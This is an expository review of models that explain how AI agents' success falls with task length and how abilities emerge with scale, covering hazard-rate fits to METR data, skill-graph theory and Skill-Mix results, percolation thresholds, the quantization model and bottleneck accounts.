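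Ord also treated the fit as indirect evidence that agents fail long tasks in the way the product model describes and recover poorly from mistakes, but the shape of the curve is not enough to support that conclusion. Holmes and Schmitt observe that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on one correct insight rather than a long derivation without errors, yet an exponential fits the results on those problems too. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake. On the rest, the hazard must be the risk of a mistake that the agent never corrects, so a low hazard could reflect either few mistakes or good recovery.

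Ord had not formally tested the fit, and he asked for someone to do so. In February 2026, after seeing METR's data fitted with a curve whose hazard rate can change, he concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

A footnote in the 2025 paper had already described how such a fall could appear when no agent's hazard changes during any task. Some tasks may be riskier per minute than others of the same length. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks give an agent a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half give it a half-life of three hours:

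| Human task time | Success on the riskier tasks | Success on the safer tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard over the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 79% | 46% | 54% |
| 2 hours | 1.6% | 63% | 32% | 30% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 50% | 25% | 22% |
| 4 hours | 0.02% | 40% | 20% | 21% |

The apparent hazard falls by more than half, although it is constant within every task. By the second hour the agent has failed nearly all the riskier tasks, so the rest of the curve describes the safer ones. METR's tasks meet the condition for this effect because, according to Kwa and colleagues, tasks with equal human times "vary widely in difficulty for models".

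The low T80 estimates also fit this explanation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of constant-hazard tasks can produce METR's log-logistic curve exactly whenever T80 is a quarter of T50 or less. In that case, the curve alone can't rule out a constant hazard within each task.

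## Success as a combination of skills

The constant-hazard model predicts success from task length alone. Skill-combination models instead predict it from the number of different skills a task needs. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) develops the most detailed of these models to explain why larger language models gain many skills at about the same time and can use them together.

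### Skills, texts and questions

Arora and Goyal start with a network, which they call a skill graph, that connects skills to text pieces. A skill is an ability such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and a text piece is a passage between a paragraph and a few pages long. A line joins a skill to a text piece if a reader needs that skill to understand it.

Arora and Goyal use an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, understand "because", and know something about permits and demonstrations. Another passage with an ambiguous pronoun would need the same pronoun skill but different knowledge. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that each piece of text needs k skills, drawn at random from a common list. Nobody has to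 write out the list, which can be almost as long as the training text.

Arora and Goyal measure understanding with multiple-choice questions about a text, such as who feared violence. They define a model's competence on a skill as its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, even if the model failed at only one of them. This understates competence, but it lets them avoid defining what a skill is or what combining skills involves.

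### A scaling law instead of a theory of training

Nobody can yet work out from the mathematics of training which skills a model will learn. Arora and Goyal rely instead on scaling laws, which describe how a model's cross-entropy loss has fallen with size in experiments. In the law for the Chinchilla models, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens has a loss of

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

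The 1.61 is the loss that no model can remove, because a writer could often have chosen several different next words. The other two terms make up the excess loss, which reflects the model's own shortcomings. Making both N and D ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss, but the total hardly changes because the constant dominates it. Arora and Goyal use this to explain how tiny improvements in total loss can accompany large changes in behaviour.

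They then assume that a model's loss on suitable multiple-choice questions matches its excess loss on ordinary text to within a factor of about 1.1. On the question of who feared violence, people are certain of the answer, so if a model is split evenly between the two options, all of its loss is excess. Arora and Goyal prove a limited version of this link, for artificial questions that ask which of two lists contains the next word. The general version remains an assumption, and it is hard to check because excess loss cannot be measured from the text alone.

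### Where the mistakes can fall

A model that makes mistakes on 10% of text pieces could have a much higher error rate on some skills, because its mistakes could be concentrated on texts that need those skills. Nothing known about training rules this out. Arora and Goyal's main theorem limits the concentration using only the randomness of the skill graph. Each text piece draws its skills at random, so any large set of texts involves many different skills, and only a few skills can have much more than their proportional share of the mistakes.

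Let θ be the share of text pieces with mistakes, which is at most twice the average loss on the questions. All but a share α of the skills then have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

$$k\,\theta\;\mathrm{KL}(\beta\alpha\,\|\,\alpha) > H(\theta)$$

H(θ) is the binary entropy, −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), which measures how many ways there are to choose the texts that contain the mistakes. KL(a‖b) is the relative entropy, a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The left side measures how unlikely a random graph is to link one such set of texts so heavily to so few skills. If that improbability outweighs the number of possible sets, then almost certainly no set concentrates the mistakes that much.

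The next table, calculated from this condition, shows the error rate that at least 80% of skills stay below when 10% of texts contain mistakes.

| Skills needed per text | Highest error rate for the best 80% of skills |
|---|---|
| 2 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 24% |

The guarantee is looser than the 10% average because it covers the worst placement of the mistakes. It gets tighter as texts require more skills. Arora and Goyal therefore predict that, at equal loss, models learn skills better from complex text than from simple text. They knew of no study that had tested this.

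### From single skills to combinations

Arora and Goyal extend the theorem to combinations of skills by joining k′ randomly chosen text pieces into one longer piece. If the average loss on the questions for one piece is δ, it is k′δ for the longer piece. The longer piece needs k × k′ skills, which they treat as k random groups of k′ skills each. They apply the theorem to these groups instead of single skills.

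A model with an excess loss of δ/k′ therefore has the same guarantee for groups of k′ skills as a model with an excess loss of δ has for single skills. A tenfold scale-up halves a model's excess loss, so it doubles the size of the skill groups the model can handle equally well. If a model is reasonably good at single skills, one ten times larger should be as good at pairs, and one a thousand times larger should be as good at groups of eight. These are lower bounds, so real models could improve faster.

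Adding the errors of k′ skills, each with a failure rate of d, gives a success rate of 1 − k′d. When d is small, this is close to the product model's (1 − d)^k′. With four skills and d = 1%, the sum gives 96% and the product gives 96.06%, but with d = 20% they give 20% and 41%. Arora and Goyal add the errors because they make no assumption about whether mistakes coincide. Their sum is the same worst case that applied earlier to steps with dependent errors. In both models, halving the error rate makes up for doubling the number of parts, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either.

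Arora and Goyal write that performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale, even if it can look like a quick transition on a logarithmic axis, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". Success also rises gradually in the product model when each tenfold increase in compute only halves errors. Arora and Goyal use random-graph theory only to bound how concentrated mistakes can be, whereas other skill-graph models have a true threshold because a giant connected component appears suddenly.

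### More combinations than training text

With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ordered groups of eight. Arora and Goyal imagine a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. Three tenfold scale-ups bring the training text to 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens, and by the doubling rule the model should then handle most groups of eight. The training text can contain only a tiny share of these groups, so the model must be able to use combinations it has never seen. Arora and Goyal contrast this with the "stochastic parrots" view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text.

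The conclusion depends more on the scaling law than on the graph. The law describes loss on new text, so it already reflects models' ability to generalize. If the assumptions hold, whatever explains the scaling law also explains why models can use unseen combinations of skills. The theory does not describe how a model combines skills.

### Skill-Mix

Arora helped design a test of this ability, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). The test uses 101 language skills with Wikipedia entries or listings and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, the researchers drew k skills and one topic at random, then asked a chatbot for a short text on the topic that showed all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. In one question, the chatbot had to write about duelling and include a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics.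 The researchers spent an average of more than seven minutes on each question with four skills.

A text got full marks only if it showed every skill, stayed on topic, was coherent and had the right length. Each chatbot had three attempts at each of 100 combinations, and GPT-4 graded every attempt three times. Only the best attempt counted, so the scores are higher than the success rate for one attempt. The table compares the full-mark scores with a product calculated from Yu and colleagues' figures for the average share of skills shown correctly. In that average, a text that fails on topic, coherence or length counts as zero.

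| Skills | GPT-4: share of skills shown | Product | Full marks | GPT-3.5 Turbo: share of skills shown | Product | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 75% | 56% | 53% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 68% | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 52% | 54% | 9% | 8% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 36% | 51% | 3% | 4% |
| 6 | 84% | 35% | 29% | – | – | – |

The product fits GPT-3.5 Turbo closely but is somewhat too high for GPT-4 on the longer combinations. Both models showed a smaller share of the skills as the number of skills grew. If GPT-4 had still shown 96% of the skills, as it did with pairs, it would have got full marks on 78% of the six-skill questions, not 29%. The length limit does not explain the drop, because it allows more text per skill in larger groups, rising from half a sentence for pairs to five-sixths of a sentence for groups of six.

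Meta's LLaMA-2 models allow a rough check of the doubling rule because they share the same training text. The 70-billion-parameter model has ten times the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model but no more training text. With the Chinchilla constants and LLaMA-2's 2 trillion tokens, its excess loss would be only about 30% lower, which would raise the group size from two to about three. The smaller model got full marks on 5% of pairs. The larger one got full marks on 2% of groups of three and on no groups of four, where a full doubling would predict at least 5%. This is compatible with the theory, but with 100 questions, the comparison is between five successes and two.

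Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successful combinations could have been in its training text. They used a harder version of the test, which left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for skills that an answer mentioned by name. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of five-skill questions and 8% of six-skill questions. From the frequency of skills and topics in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, they calculated that at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones would appear there. So at least two-fifths of the five-skill successes, and nearly all the six-skill ones, would be new. The estimate assumes that skills occur in text independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. GPT-4's training text may also have been larger than RedPajama.

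### Training models to combine skills

If combining skills adds no difficulty, a model that improves on single skills should improve on pairs too. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-13B (13 billion parameters) on texts that GPT-4 had written for Skill-Mix. The table gives the model's full-mark scores on literary and rhetorical skills.

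| Texts used for fine-tuning | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| One skill each | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| One to three skills | 89% | 51% | 24% | 8% |

Practice on single skills raised the single-skill score to 87%. Multiplying the scores for two skills would give 76% for pairs, but the model got only 15%, slightly less than before. Part of this gap comes from the length limit, since a pair has to share one sentence while a single skill has a sentence to itself. This model's pair score rose only when the training texts contained pairs. The result varies between models, since practice on single skills raised the pair score of Mistral-7B, another small model, from 18% to 43%.

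Training on combinations also helped the models combine skills that had appeared only on their own in the training texts. On these skills, which included reasoning and common sense, LLaMA-2-13B's score for groups of three rose from 4% to 37%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 8% to 49%. Both models also improved on groups of four, although no training text had more than three skills. Claude 3 Opus graded the texts more generously than GPT-4 but found the same trend, so the improvement was not just due to GPT-4 favouring its own style.

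Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" for combining, which they note goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory. If combining is itself a skill, every combination needs it, so the skills in a combination are not all drawn at random from a list. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) supports this view. It finds that a model has to recognize that a task is composite and match each skill to the right step in order to use worked examples in a prompt well. In its theoretical analysis, the error of a learner that ignores this structure grows linearly with the number of steps.

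### Multiplied abilities in an image model

Language models learn too many overlapping skills for anyone to follow each one separately. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied a much simpler case. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw one object with a given shape, size and colour. Each attribute had two possible values, so there were eight kinds of object, but the training images showed only four. The four unseen kinds included the small blue triangle, which differed in at least two attributes from every object in the training images.

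The model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data. It kept using red, the most common colour, until about the tenth pass, and only around the fortieth did it suddenly start producing small blue triangles. The researchers trained a classifier for each attribute and multiplied the three probabilities to get the accuracy for the whole object. That product jumped, while an additive score rose smoothly.

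The jump in the product is weak evidence that skills combine by multiplication, because Okawa and colleagues built multiplication into the score. The separate attribute scores are more informative because they show that the model learned shape and size early but colour only late in training, which delayed the combination.

Okawa and colleagues also give a formula. If a model has a fixed chance p of learning each of n abilities in any training step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned them all by step t is

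$$P = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

For p = 5%, a model needs 14 steps to have an even chance of knowing one ability, 24 for two, 36 for four and 49 for eight. Each doubling adds roughly the same number of steps, so hard combinations follow easy ones fairly quickly. More abilities lengthen both the flat start and the climb, which takes about 43 steps from 10% to 90% for one ability and 58 for eight. The curve for eight looks more abrupt mainly because it stays near zero for longer. These are steps in the training of one model, and Okawa and colleagues describe the extension to larger models as a hypothesis that would explain jumps only in part.

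### The cost of combining in newer models

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of everyday problems that need one common-sense choice and one arithmetic operation. One problem is to work out how many of the tools listed in a garage should go into a cabinet for electrical items. Alazraki and colleagues gave 61 language models each whole question and also its two halves separately. The median model got both halves right for nearly 75% of the questions but answered only 42% of the whole questions correctly. People without special expertise got both halves right for 79% of the questions and answered 83% of the whole questions correctly. Correlated errors between the halves cannot explain the models' gap, because Alazraki and colleagues counted how often a model got both halves of the same question right.

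Alazraki and colleagues found almost no gap on two older benchmarks, one of which combines two facts and the other two arithmetic steps. This suggests that the size of the gap depends on which skills a task combines. They report that mixed questions seem to be rare in training data and that models tended to treat them as pure arithmetic. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports a gap on chains of simple facts, such as from a park to its country and then to that country's capital. Its prompts were bare pairs of inputs and outputs, while AgentCoMa's prompts had models write out their reasoning, which may explain the difference.

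In Arora and Goyal's proof, the combined tasks are separate texts placed one after another. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested whether models make more errors when tasks are combined this way. They chose problems that a model had solved in three out of three attempts, put several unrelated ones in a single prompt, and compared the accuracy on each problem with fresh runs of the problem alone. With ten graduate-level science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy per question fell by about 7 percentage points. If a model's accuracy per question fell from nearly 100% to 93% and its errors were independent, it would have a 48% chance of getting all ten right.

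The models wrote less reasoning for each problem as the number of problems grew. At the median rate of decline, a problem in a prompt of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Performance fell most on problems that needed long reasoning and barely changed on short factual questions. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so running out of space was not the cause. Li and colleagues then took the problems that a model tended to fail when they were combined with others and put them into smaller groups. Accuracy was about the same as on single problems, and the models still used fewer tokens. At least part of the drop in performance from combining problems therefore comes from how models allocate their reasoning, which better training or prompting could change.

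### How far the theory survives

The AgentCoMa results are evidence against random mixing, since common sense and arithmetic seem to occur together less often than random draws would imply. Missing combinations can cause errors, as they did in Okawa and colleagues' image model. When one attribute value appeared in training only on small triangles, the model drew small triangles even when asked for circles. Fine-tuning on some of the missing combinations did not fix the problem, and sometimes made the model forget what it had already learned.

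Arora and Goyal's framework has partial answers. It allows for several clusters of text, such as news, science and code, that draw on the same skills, and it predicts improvement within each. It guarantees competence only on text like the training text, so a failure on an artificial mix of tasks does not refute the theorem. Arora and Goyal also say many skills and combinations may never be learned. If certain combinations are hard in ordinary text, the excess loss already includes the mistakes they cause.

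The same restriction limits how far Skill-Mix supports the theory, because its random combinations of skills are also unlike ordinary text. The restriction matters for agents too, because a long task can require a combination of skills that is rare in training text. Applying the doubling rule to such a task assumes that the model combines its skills as well there as in ordinary writing, but the experiments by Zhao, Alazraki, Li and their colleagues show that models often do not.

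## Thresholds when skills connect or are learned all at once

In the product model, success on a long task can look abrupt even though step accuracy improves smoothly. Two other accounts involve an abrupt change in the model's underlying abilities. In one, a language model becomes able to combine most of its skills at about the same time, once enough links connect them. In the other, the model learns each skill abruptly, and progress looks smooth only when averaged over many skills.

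### The giant component

Suppose we link random pairs among 1,000 skills, where a link means that a model can use the two skills together. Let c be the mean degree, the average number of links per skill. When c is below 1, the skills form small separate clusters, and even the largest contains a negligible share of them. When c is above 1, a single cluster, called the giant component, contains a substantial share of the skills. The study of such thresholds is called percolation theory.

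The share g of skills in the giant component follows from the share outside it. A skill is outside if none of its links leads to a skill inside. On average cg of its links lead inside, and the chance of having none is exp(−cg), so

$$g = 1 - e^{-cg}$$

Up to c = 1, the only solution is g = 0. Above that, a positive solution appears, which is roughly 2(c − 1) when c is just above 1. The curve therefore has a corner at c = 1 but no jump.

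Suppose a model can combine any two skills joined by a path of links, even if the path runs through other skills. If a task needs five randomly chosen skills, the chance that all five are in the giant component is g⁵, where g is the fraction of skills in that component.

| Mean degree c | Skills in the giant component | Success on a five-skill task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
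| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% |

At c = 2, the 1,000 skills have 1,000 links. These links directly connect 0.2% of all pairs of skills, but about 63% of pairs are connected either directly or through other skills.

The last column is again a product, with the disconnected share 1 − g in place of the step error rate. But this share stays at 100% up to the threshold and then falls roughly exponentially as links accumulate. Success on the five-skill task climbs from 10% to 90% as c rises from 1.6 to 4, a 2.5-fold increase. In the product model, the same climb requires a 22-fold cut in the step error rate. Which of these changes takes less compute depends on how fast compute adds links and removes errors.

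A pass/fail test would also miss the threshold, because at c = 1.1 the giant component already exists but the five-skill task succeeds only about once in 6,000 attempts.

### Skills at several levels

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) uses the giant component to explain jumps in language models. It represents knowledge as small units called concepts. A language model learns a concept from a text if it already knows every other concept in that text. Concepts give access to skills, which come in levels. A skill above the first level also requires several skills from the level below. Two skills at the same level become linked when enough pairs of their concepts have appeared together in the training text and the language model has all the prerequisites for both.

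More compute makes it possible to train a larger model on more text, which adds links until the mean degree at a given level passes 1. Accuracy on a task that needs m skills from that level is then at least gᵐ. Arora and Goyal's skill graph has no such threshold.

Nayak and Varshney calculate an accuracy curve for a single level that is close to a step. The giant component explains only part of this steepness, since on its own it would spread the climb over a 2.5-fold increase in links. The rule for forming links also makes the curve steeper. If a link requires hundreds of shared concept pairs, most pairs of skills reach that number at nearly the same amount of compute, so the mean degree rises sharply.

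Most real tasks need skills from more than one level. Higher levels pass their thresholds later because they need more shared concepts and more prerequisites. Accuracy on a mixed set of tasks is therefore a weighted average of many steps. Nayak and Varshney calculate this for 100 levels of 1,000 skills each, with tasks that need two to seven skills. If the tasks' levels cluster around the middle, the steps combine into a smooth S-shaped curve. If they form three separate clusters with 40%, 40% and 20% of the tasks, accuracy rises in three stages with plateaus between them. They conclude that a plateau may be followed by another jump.

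That flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, because some mix of levels will reproduce almost any rising curve. A benchmark score can also level off because the remaining questions are faulty. Nayak and Varshney calculated their results and did not measure skills or links in a trained model.

The most important assumption is that a model that has seen skill A with B and B with C can combine A with C. The fine-tuning experiments on Skill-Mix cast some doubt on this, because the models also got better at combining skills that had appeared only on their own in the fine-tuning texts. Those texts created no links between these skills, so the gain looks more like a general ability to combine skills than like new paths in a graph.

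### Percolation in an artificial language

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tested a threshold of this kind on a trained network. They invented a language with a simple grammar, 900 nouns, called entities, and 18,000 properties. They divided both equally into ten classes, and an entity can take only properties from its own class. In English terms, a telephone can ring but cannot walk. Each entity appeared in the training text with only a fraction of its class's properties. The researchers trained a small GPT-style model to write sentences in this language, unscramble shuffled ones, and build sentences around given words. Every training step used new sentences, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data.

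The model learned in stages. Its sentences became grammatical within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects, and its unscrambling scores jumped soon afterwards. Descriptive properties (such as "tall") took far longer. Its accuracy on them stayed only slightly above the 10% expected from picking a class at random until roughly 10,000 steps, then rose steadily to 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorizing the pairs in the training text would have given 15% on average and 20% at best, so the model must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

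All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these jumps, because the training loss also dropped suddenly at the boundaries between stages. Lubana and colleagues also object to the "mirage" argument on the grounds that a continuous score can be smooth because it ignores what makes an answer good. If the right sum is 21, both 22 and 11 have one wrong digit and get the same partial credit, although 22 is much closer.

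To explain the last stage, they draw a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other, and a line for every pair that has occurred in training. If "man" has occurred with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" has occurred with "walk", a path runs from "lawyer" to "stoic", and a model could infer that lawyers can be stoic. With few lines, most such paths are missing. A giant component appears when the number of lines reaches about

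$$\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}$$

where |E| is the number of entities and |K| the number of properties. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 lines out of 16.2 million possible pairs.

A testable prediction is that quadrupling the number of properties in the language should double the number of training steps before the transition. If the model instead needed to see a fixed share of all pairs, the number of steps would quadruple. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties and divided the training steps by its square root, the transitions lined up, both for choosing valid properties and for the probability the model gave them. As expected, the timing of grammar and verb learning did not shift, because neither depends on the number of descriptive properties.

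The prediction failed for unscrambling sentences that contain these properties, where the delay grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. When the researchers doubled the number of entities to 1,800, this exponent rose to almost 2, while the exponent for choosing valid properties remained 0.5. They have no explanation, but suspect that the model also has to learn how to unscramble, and that this interacts with the rest of what it learns. So percolation predicted when the model would learn the structure of the language, but not when it would succeed at a task that uses that structure, which is what matters for forecasting agents' success.

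The evidence for a percolation threshold comes only from this toy system. Lubana and colleagues left open whether the same approach could predict jumps in real language models.

### Abrupt skills under a smooth average

The explanation can also run in the opposite direction, from abrupt parts to a smooth whole. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, such as continuing a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. Usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to

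$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

In the simplest version, each prediction relies on one quantum, and learning that quantum always lowers the loss on that prediction by the same amount. After a model learns n quanta, its excess loss is proportional to the share of predictions that rely on quanta it hasn't learned, and this share is proportional to n^(−α). The average loss therefore follows a smooth scaling law even though the model learns each quantum in a jump.

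With α = 0.4, a network that has learned the 10 most common quanta still lacks the quantum it needs for 31% of predictions. That share falls to 13% with 100 quanta and 5% with 1,000. Learning the 100th quantum takes the network from failure to success wherever that quantum applies, but it applies to only 0.05% of predictions, so the improvement would not be noticeable in the average.

When each jump happens depends on how rare the quantum is in the training data. If a network needs the same number of examples to learn any quantum, one that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much data. Michaud and colleagues point out that one could therefore forecast when a new ability will appear by estimating how often it would help in the training text.

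They demonstrated the idea on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of zeros and ones. The first part specifies which of 500 subtasks to do, and the other 100 digits are the data. For each subtask, the network must learn which three digits matter and determine whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks appear far more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. As the researchers increased the amount of training data or the network's width, the network went from guessing to solving each subtask at a particular scale, generally solving the more common subtasks first. The average loss, however, fell smoothly as a power law.

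Parity is close to the ideal case for this theory. A network that has found two of the three digits is still right only half the time, because the third digit can reverse the answer. The experiment shows that jumps can add up to a smooth curve, but it is not evidence that skills in ordinary text are equally indivisible.

### Why a single skill can arrive late

Michaud and colleagues assumed the jumps, whereas Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive them for the same parity problem. They represent the strength of each skill as the product of two adjustable numbers, like the weights in two successive layers of a network. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the other. Both start small, so both grow slowly at first, and then each speeds up the other. If r is the share of a skill that the network has learned after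 training time T, and r₀ is the share it starts with, then

$$r(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r_0}-1\right)e^{-vT}}$$

where the speed v is proportional to how often the skill occurs in the data.

With r₀ at one millionth, for example, the skill climbs from 10% to 90% while training time increases by less than 40%. A model with a single layer has no such feedback. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that its skills follow 1 − e^(−vT) and start improving immediately, so reaching 90% takes about 22 times as much training as reaching 10%. Neither formula contains a true threshold, but on most charts the smooth two-layer curve would be hard to tell from a jump.

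Nam and colleagues compared their formulas with a real two-layer network learning five parity skills. They fitted the formulas to the first skill only, then predicted when the other four would appear. The predictions were close for training time, amount of data (about 800 examples per skill) and network size (about four hidden units per skill), though the results for network size varied much more between runs. The real network took longer than predicted to finish learning a skill, partly because several of its units learned the same skill at different speeds. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, also learned the skills at times that followed the predicted power law. The theory treats skills as separate, so it cannot describe skills that interact in complicated ways.

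### Jumps inside language models

Testing each component alone can distinguish these accounts from the product model, which assumes that each component's score improves smoothly. In the quantization model, the score stays near chance and then jumps. If skills have to connect, each may improve smoothly on its own, but success on combinations stays far below the product of the separate scores until the threshold. Smooth component scores from small models would help forecast what larger ones can do, but a score still at chance would not show that a jump is coming.

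Michaud and colleagues looked for jumps in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. They compared the loss on individual tokens across models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. The loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. The theory can account for this by assuming that those tokens depend on several quanta. The researchers admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and they call universal discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption". Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run per size.

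They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to use the same parts of the network. Many groups looked like recognizable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank to the power −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result agrees with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

The best-known jump within a single model's training is the formation of induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists it among several sudden changes hidden by a smooth loss curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) searched for such changes without deciding in advance which skills to look for. It split the loss by training example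 and by direction of movement in the network's weights, then grouped examples whose losses changed together. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, the ordinary loss on each example revealed only which digit the model was predicting, while the split by direction also revealed the skill of carrying. The method also found interpretable groups in English text. But it dates a breakthrough by the moment when a curve bends most sharply, and even a gradual curve has such a moment, so finding one does not establish that the model learned the skill abruptly.

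Scaling laws are a more indirect test. The quantization model predicts that loss falls with the number of parameters to the power −α, and with training steps to the power −α/(α + 1). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the parameter exponent is accurate but that the training-step exponent is usually too small, so loss falls faster during training than predicted. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quantization model to derive a law for training on limited text. In this law, model size and unique data jointly limit how many quanta a language model can learn. A good fit to such a law would not prove that learning is discrete, since theories without quanta also produce power laws.

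The broadest of these studies of language models measured the order in which skills appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals. Tasks reached a fixed accuracy in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and combinations mostly came after their parts. All the accounts, including the product model, predict that combinations come later. If two parts are independent, their combination reaches 80% accuracy only when each part is near 89%. Liu and colleagues chose not to measure how sharp each rise was, and about 20 checkpoints per model would have been too few to show the shape of a fast rise.

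## Success decided by the hardest requirement

If an agent either has a skill or lacks it, as the quantization model assumes, lacking a single skill could make it fail a long task. Bottleneck models start from this idea and treat each step as a requirement with a certain difficulty. The agent fails if any requirement is too hard for it, even if it can do all the other steps reliably. Length matters in these models only because longer tasks contain more requirements, or harder ones.

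### Evidence that single requirements decide

Two tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Kwa and colleagues tested three models on issues from METR's own code, including two that took the staff about five minutes each. The first required adding simple comments to ten Python files, and no model completed it in about 30 runs. On the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in all five runs and GPT-4o scored zero in all five. Outside contractors took 93 minutes on the first and 69 on the second, so their times don't explain the contrast either. If the risk of a random slip depended only on length, a mixture of passes and failures on both issues would be more likely.

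A weakness in one ability can hold a model back across a whole field. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of poor perception. Sometimes a task's length does not predict success. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and METR's Thomas Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

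Progress on a single task can also be abrupt. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note by the statistician Alexander Barry for METR (2026), compares Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, on the six public tasks that the older model did not always pass. The success rate rose from 0% to 83% on a task about working out a hidden formula and from 0% to 100% on one machine-learning research task, but stayed at 0% on another of the six. METR's estimate of T50 rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between the two models. Even a threefold cut in hazard across all tasks would have raised a 10% success rate only to 46%.

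Each of these rates comes from only a handful of runs, and the tasks are an unusually favourable sample. Excluding the public tasks lowers the T50 of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. But Barry also notes that the model seems especially good at optimization tasks. This fits a gain in one ability better than a general gain in reliability.

### The same curve without random failures

Suppose every requirement has a difficulty on a single scale, and let F(x) be the share of requirements with difficulty x or less. An agent of ability a meets every requirement of difficulty a or less and no harder ones. It therefore completes a task exactly when the task's hardest requirement has difficulty a or less, and the result is the same on every run.

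Now draw tasks at random, each with n independent requirements of difficulty d₁ to dₙ. Each requirement is within the agent's reach with probability F(a), so the average success rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = P\big(\max(d_1,\dots,d_n) \le a\big) = F(a)^n$$

This is the product model's pⁿ, with F(a) in place of the step accuracy p. The step error rate e is now 1 − F(a), the share of requirements that the agent cannot meet, rather than how often the agent slips.

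An agent that can meet 99% of requirements would average 50% success on tasks with 69 requirements each, the same rate as in the product model with 99% step accuracy. But it would pass every run on about half the tasks and fail every run on the rest, whereas in the product model it would pass about half its runs on every task. A plot of average success against task length would look the same in both cases, but repeated runs of the same task would show the difference. Ord's half-life could therefore describe an agent's average results even if the agent never failed at random.

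Under this formula, longer tasks are harder because a task with more requirements is more likely to include a very hard one. The next table gives the ability an agent needs to solve half of all tasks of a given length, assuming difficulty follows a normal distribution.

| Requirements per task | Share of requirements the agent must be able to meet | Ability needed, in standard deviations above the average difficulty |
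|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 2.5 |
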